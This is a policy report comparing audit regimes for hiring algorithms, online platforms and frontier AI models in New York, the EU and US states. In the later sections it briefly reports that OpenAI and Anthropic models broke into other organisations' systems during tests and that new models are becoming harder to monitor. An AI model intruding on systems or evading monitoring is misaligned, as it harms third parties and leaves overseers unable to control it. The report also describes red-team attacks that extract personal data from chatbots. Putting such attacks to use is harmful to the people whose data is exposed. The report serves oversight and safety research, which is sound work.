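The students found no published audit for about 95% of these employers, but the study can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer may not use such software, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where the students didn't look. Outsiders can't tell these cases from a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

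The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

Employers have a financial reason to hide audits with bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would help the plaintiffs. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that hiding the audit is the smaller risk. The study's findings fit this explanation, but they cannot prove that employers hid bad results for this reason.

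### What the auditors experienced

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Some of its authors had commented on the city's draft rules, and not every known auditor agreed to take part.

Auditors often struggled to get data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually controls the software and its records, and confidentiality agreements between the two sometimes prevented the auditor from getting access. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what they needed for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributes part of this problem to the law, which does not specify how auditors should get access, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

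Auditors also had considerable freedom to produce a favorable result. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would make a client look excellent. The city bans auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that some inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

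Interviewees largely disagreed on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the software, and some certified other people's audits. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought an auditor should not do. Others saw no conflict between advising and auditing. Some employers had used another department of their own company for the audit, although the final rules exclude anyone who works for the employer during the audit.

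### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or types of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in *Null Compliance*, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be among the 53%.

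The more serious problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Under the rules, auditors only have to count them and leave them out of the calculation.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have. If the software selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants of unknown race all belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie in this range:

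*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the software selects 50% of White applicants, the most-selected group, and 45 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black, the Black selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants of unknown race are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

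In 16% of reports, auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, regardless of how the software scores real applicants.

Even real records could mislead, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers. One employer might interview the top half of applicants and another only the top tenth, so a ratio calculated from their pooled data may not be accurate for either. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis. DCI Consulting Group had carried out all the audits with duplicated results.

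Some companies claimed far more than this evidence could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

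### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an official who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, studied complaint records and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls went to the wrong place instead of the department.

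The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

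The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published an audit. The city was inspecting employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that published nothing got less attention. *Null Compliance* had argued that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

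The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations when nobody had complained, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The main weakness remains that enforcement depends on complaints, and a rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved has no reason to complain.

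The department has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. He has emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is unclear whether the department has yet brought a case under Local Law 144 as part of this push.

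### The EU's audits of online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which services must be audited. This avoids the problem in New York, where employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to be audited every year at its own expense.

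The audit covers more than bias. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) explains that auditors examine how a platform assesses and reduces systemic risks, and whether it keeps voluntary commitments such as codes of conduct. A video service, for example, has to consider whether its recommendations spread illegal content.

Article 37 also has stricter independence rules. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the auditor still cannot examine something, its report must explain why.

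Every report must include a declaration of interests, the methods, the main findings and an opinion. *Auditing Recommender Systems* lists three possible opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform must act on them (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). A platform can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it will do instead.

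Large professional firms have taken on this work. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists published audit reports on services including Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat and Apple's App Store. The accountancy firm EY audited Google Search and Pinterest, among others. Pinterest published its 2024 report with redactions. When the interviews for *Auditing Work* took place, the consultancies offering audits under the EU law were not doing any under New York's law.

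One weakness of the EU audits is their vague criteria. The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, with no numerical threshold like 0.8 for when a platform has done enough. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different opinions on the same evidence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* suggested that the Commission's detailed rules on audits could specify how to assess risks systematically.

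The depth of the audits matters as much as the criteria. For example, the Act forbids platforms from using children's personal data to target advertisements at them. Suppose a platform says that it complies. An auditor could read the policy, interview the engineers and agree. A more thorough auditor would also create test accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, give them different interests, and compare the advertisements they receive. *Beyond the Checkbox* recommends testing platforms' algorithms to strengthen compliance.

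Auditors also have to choose which content to examine, and *Doing Audits Right?* considers how sampling and legal analysis could help. If lawyers read 1,000 randomly chosen posts and find 20 illegal ones, the auditor can estimate that between about 1% and 3% of all posts are illegal. If they read only posts that users reported, they learn how well the platform handles complaints but not how much illegal content goes unreported.

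### How the two laws compare

| | New York City | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The European Commission |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
| What the auditor may see | Whatever data the employer and vendor provide | All relevant data and premises |
| What it must test | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with the platform's legal duties and voluntary commitments |
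| Verdict | None required | One of three opinions |
| After a bad result | The employer publishes it but need not change anything | The platform acts on the recommendations or explains why not |
| Who enforces the law | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Mainly the European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

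New York required auditors to do a precise calculation without giving them a right to the data they needed for it. The EU gave auditors strong rights but left them to decide much of what counts as compliance. Both let the audited company choose its auditor.

### Which failures were the auditors' fault?

Auditors caused some of the failures in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found reports in which the selection rate did not match the numbers in the same table. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Most of these cases came from different views on which groups to include in the comparison, so they may reflect confusion more than carelessness. Auditors who guessed applicants' race from their names broke an explicit rule.

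The auditor's use of random test data is harder to judge. The city had set no requirements for test data, to leave room for better methods, so the auditor may not have broken any rule. But a competent auditor should have known that random scores cannot show how software treats real applicants.

Better auditors would not have prevented most of the other failures. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems they found to breaches of the rules. An honest auditor could follow the rules exactly and still leave out most applicants, pool data from employers that use the software differently, and compare scores with a median that no employer uses as a cut-off. The auditor also cannot make an employer publish the report or stop using biased software.

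The researchers' main remedies therefore concern the law more than the auditors. Groves et al. and Gerchick et al. both want a central public collection of audits, which would stop employers from quietly replacing or deleting them. Groves et al. would also put duties on vendors, who hold the data. New York City could not easily impose these duties itself, because many vendors are based outside its jurisdiction.

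## What legal powers can auditors rely on when a company refuses?

In New York City, a vendor could stop a bias audit by refusing to share its records. An auditor can overcome a refusal only with authority that the company can't withdraw. Authority can come from the company's consent, a law that requires the company to admit an auditor, or legal protection for outsiders who test a product without permission.

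| Source of authority | Example | What the auditor can examine | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | METR's work at Anthropic | Whatever the agreement allows | The auditor can report the refusal, if the agreement permits, or leave |
| A legal duty to admit an auditor | An evaluation by the European Commission | Whatever the law covers, including internal material | The authority can fine the company |
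| Protection for uninvited testers | A researcher who attacks a public chatbot to find its flaws | Whatever an ordinary customer can reach | The company need not open anything, but it can't punish the researcher for testing |

Most assessments of frontier developers depend on the developer's consent. A contract can give an auditor rights, such as Transluce's right to report refused access, but only rights the company agrees to. Voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord offer less, because they give an auditor without a contract nothing to enforce.

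### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has unusually strong powers over frontier developers. It can evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds, according to *Article 92*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the EU's AI Act. It can check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information it has requested is not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

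If the panel warns, for example, that a model can help novices attack power stations, the Commission consults a board of member states. It may also discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer before sending a request for access. The request states the Commission's reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left room to argue about a model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles the question. The Commission may ask for:

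- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

This access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission does not get all of it automatically. But the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the work. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (Uuk, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, supported this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them.

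The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $1,500 a day that New York City can charge an employer. In an urgent case, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

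The implementing regulation does not mention interviews with staff, so an evaluator who wants to know why managers ignored a warning may have to rely on documents and what the developer says in discussions. The power also belongs only to the Commission, so METR or Apollo Research could use it only if the Commission appointed them to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

### Whom the Commission may appoint

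The Commission can appoint independent experts through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert and give their reasons, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of Transluce's team.

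Uuk thought the draft rules on independence were too weak. The EU's medicines agency, for example, bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. But Uuk accepted that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and proposed letting experts come straight from developers until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a developer.

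The Commission adopted some of these ideas. The table compares the March draft, as PPC Land and Uuk describe it, with the final text.

| | Draft of March 2026 | Regulation of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Possible | Possible, if it suits the purpose of the evaluation |
| Logging of the evaluators' work | The Commission can have it disabled and removed | The Commission can have it disabled |
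| Experts' past contracts | The previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Declaration of experts' interests | Not required | Required |
| Wait before experts join a developer | None | None |
| Developer's time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Publication of evaluation findings | Not required | Not required |

The condition on employee-level access partly addresses an objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. The association had complained that the draft's standard would vary between companies because each gives its employees different access.

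The regulation sets no waiting period before the Commission's own evaluators can take a job with a developer whose model they have judged, which is a notable gap. It also doesn't require them to report such a job, although a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts who see confidential parts of the Commission's file must report any job they take with the developer or a competitor in the next three years.

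Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation. Without that duty, the public could learn less from an evaluation than it does from METR's work, even if the evaluation went deeper than any METR has done.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time later that month, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

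By October, the AI Office was pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays reporting that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

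*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it does not seem to have demanded access to either company's models yet. The requests could still lead to such a demand, because insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

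The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

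Whether the exemption applies matters most for models that a company uses only internally. If it covers them, the Commission's right to demand weights would be weakest for the models that outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine. The case for applying the Act is stronger if the company later sells the model, because the tests are then part of preparing it for the market.

The Commission also needs people to do the work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the Commission's powers took effect. Virkkunen said in July that the EU would seek more capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have it operating by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*).

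The AI Office is also considering how embedded assessments should work. The European Commission has called for proposals ahead of a workshop in January 2027. It asks who could grade embedded evaluators, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report.

### What American law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act does not require audits either, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

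The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in January 2028.

The developer hires the auditor and must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this includes unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The auditor can therefore check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, which could delay the audit if they are too strict.

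*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. This gives auditors a clear standard in a field with few settled ones, but it also lets the company decide how demanding that standard is. A developer that promises three weeks of outside testing before each release and once allows only two has clearly broken its promise. Another could pass despite taking less care if it promises "appropriate testing" and runs a short quiz. Developers may respond by promising less, but customers and journalists could notice because the frameworks are published.

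OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in the three states as the basis for a national standard. The two companies' support suggests that they consider the cost bearable, but audits are also easier for companies to support when they are checked against rules they write themselves.

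The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee private auditors, called independent verification organisations (DLA Piper, 2026). Large frontier developers would have to hire one, but would apparently still choose which licensed firm to use. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study whether such a system would work.

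The federal government's current scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. But government agencies fund them, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from those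 agencies.

| Measure | Outside assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | The developer | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | – | Enacted |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework | The developer | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
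| Great American AI Act | Audit by a licensed organisation | The developer, from licensed organisations | Discussion draft |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber abilities | The government | Voluntary for developers |

### Protection for people who test without permission

None of these laws helps a researcher who has not been appointed by a company or government. At a 2024 workshop summarised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data. To show that a chatbot has this flaw, a researcher has to make it reveal private information, which can look much like the misuse the company forbids.

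A developer's terms of use may prohibit attempts to get round its safeguards, and the developer can close the account of anyone who tries. A researcher may also fear prosecution or a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is often unclear how these laws apply to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot, but even a weak lawsuit could be too expensive for a university researcher to fight.

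A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith. Many speakers at the workshop wanted both legal and technical protections, which could mean that a company promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers need both because a suspended account would end the work even if nobody went to court. In return, researchers might have to avoid harming users, collect no more personal data than necessary, and give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

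Software security has reporting channels, legal protections and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The workshop's organisers said in 2024 that general-purpose AI did not yet have equivalents. A flaw in one developer's model can affect every company that builds a product on it, and Carlini said it was not obvious whom a researcher should tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for reporting AI flaws that includes a process for settling disputes, which would help when a company insists that a reported flaw is normal behaviour.

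Companies can grant permission themselves, as OpenAI did when it invited outside specialists to join its Red Teaming Network. But an invitation protects only the people who receive it, and a company is unlikely to invite its harshest critics. A legal safe harbour would cover critics too, and the company could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

A safe harbour would help most with public products, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool that anyone can apply through. It would not give researchers access to weights, logs or internal models, so it cannot replace a legal duty to admit auditors.

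### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsion is that a developer with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. In an open letter that Uuk describes in the newsletter, three civil society groups point out that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

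The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. A law like Illinois's reduces this problem for frontier models because it covers only a handful of large companies and leaves more than a year to prepare. The shortage would be much worse if a law required equally deep audits of every company that builds on a frontier model. Governments could also worsen it by competing with nonprofits for the same people.

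Immature standards are a stronger objection to some kinds of compulsory audit than to others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and followed its release procedure. Certifying that a model is safe is much harder, and if the law required auditors to do it, a guess could be treated as an official guarantee. A law could begin by requiring the checks that auditors already know how to do, and require auditors to state what they couldn't establish.

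Brundage and colleagues' estimates suggest that cost is a minor objection for the largest developers. But the price of even a basic audit could stop a small company or an open-source project from releasing a model, which is a good reason to limit compulsory audits to large developers or high-risk uses.

Security is the most serious objection to giving outsiders deep access by law. The EU's regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them. But the power to switch off logging creates a new problem, because a developer that can't see what an evaluator's account is doing also can't tell if an intruder has taken it over. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log, which the developer can't see, and having someone watch it during the evaluation.
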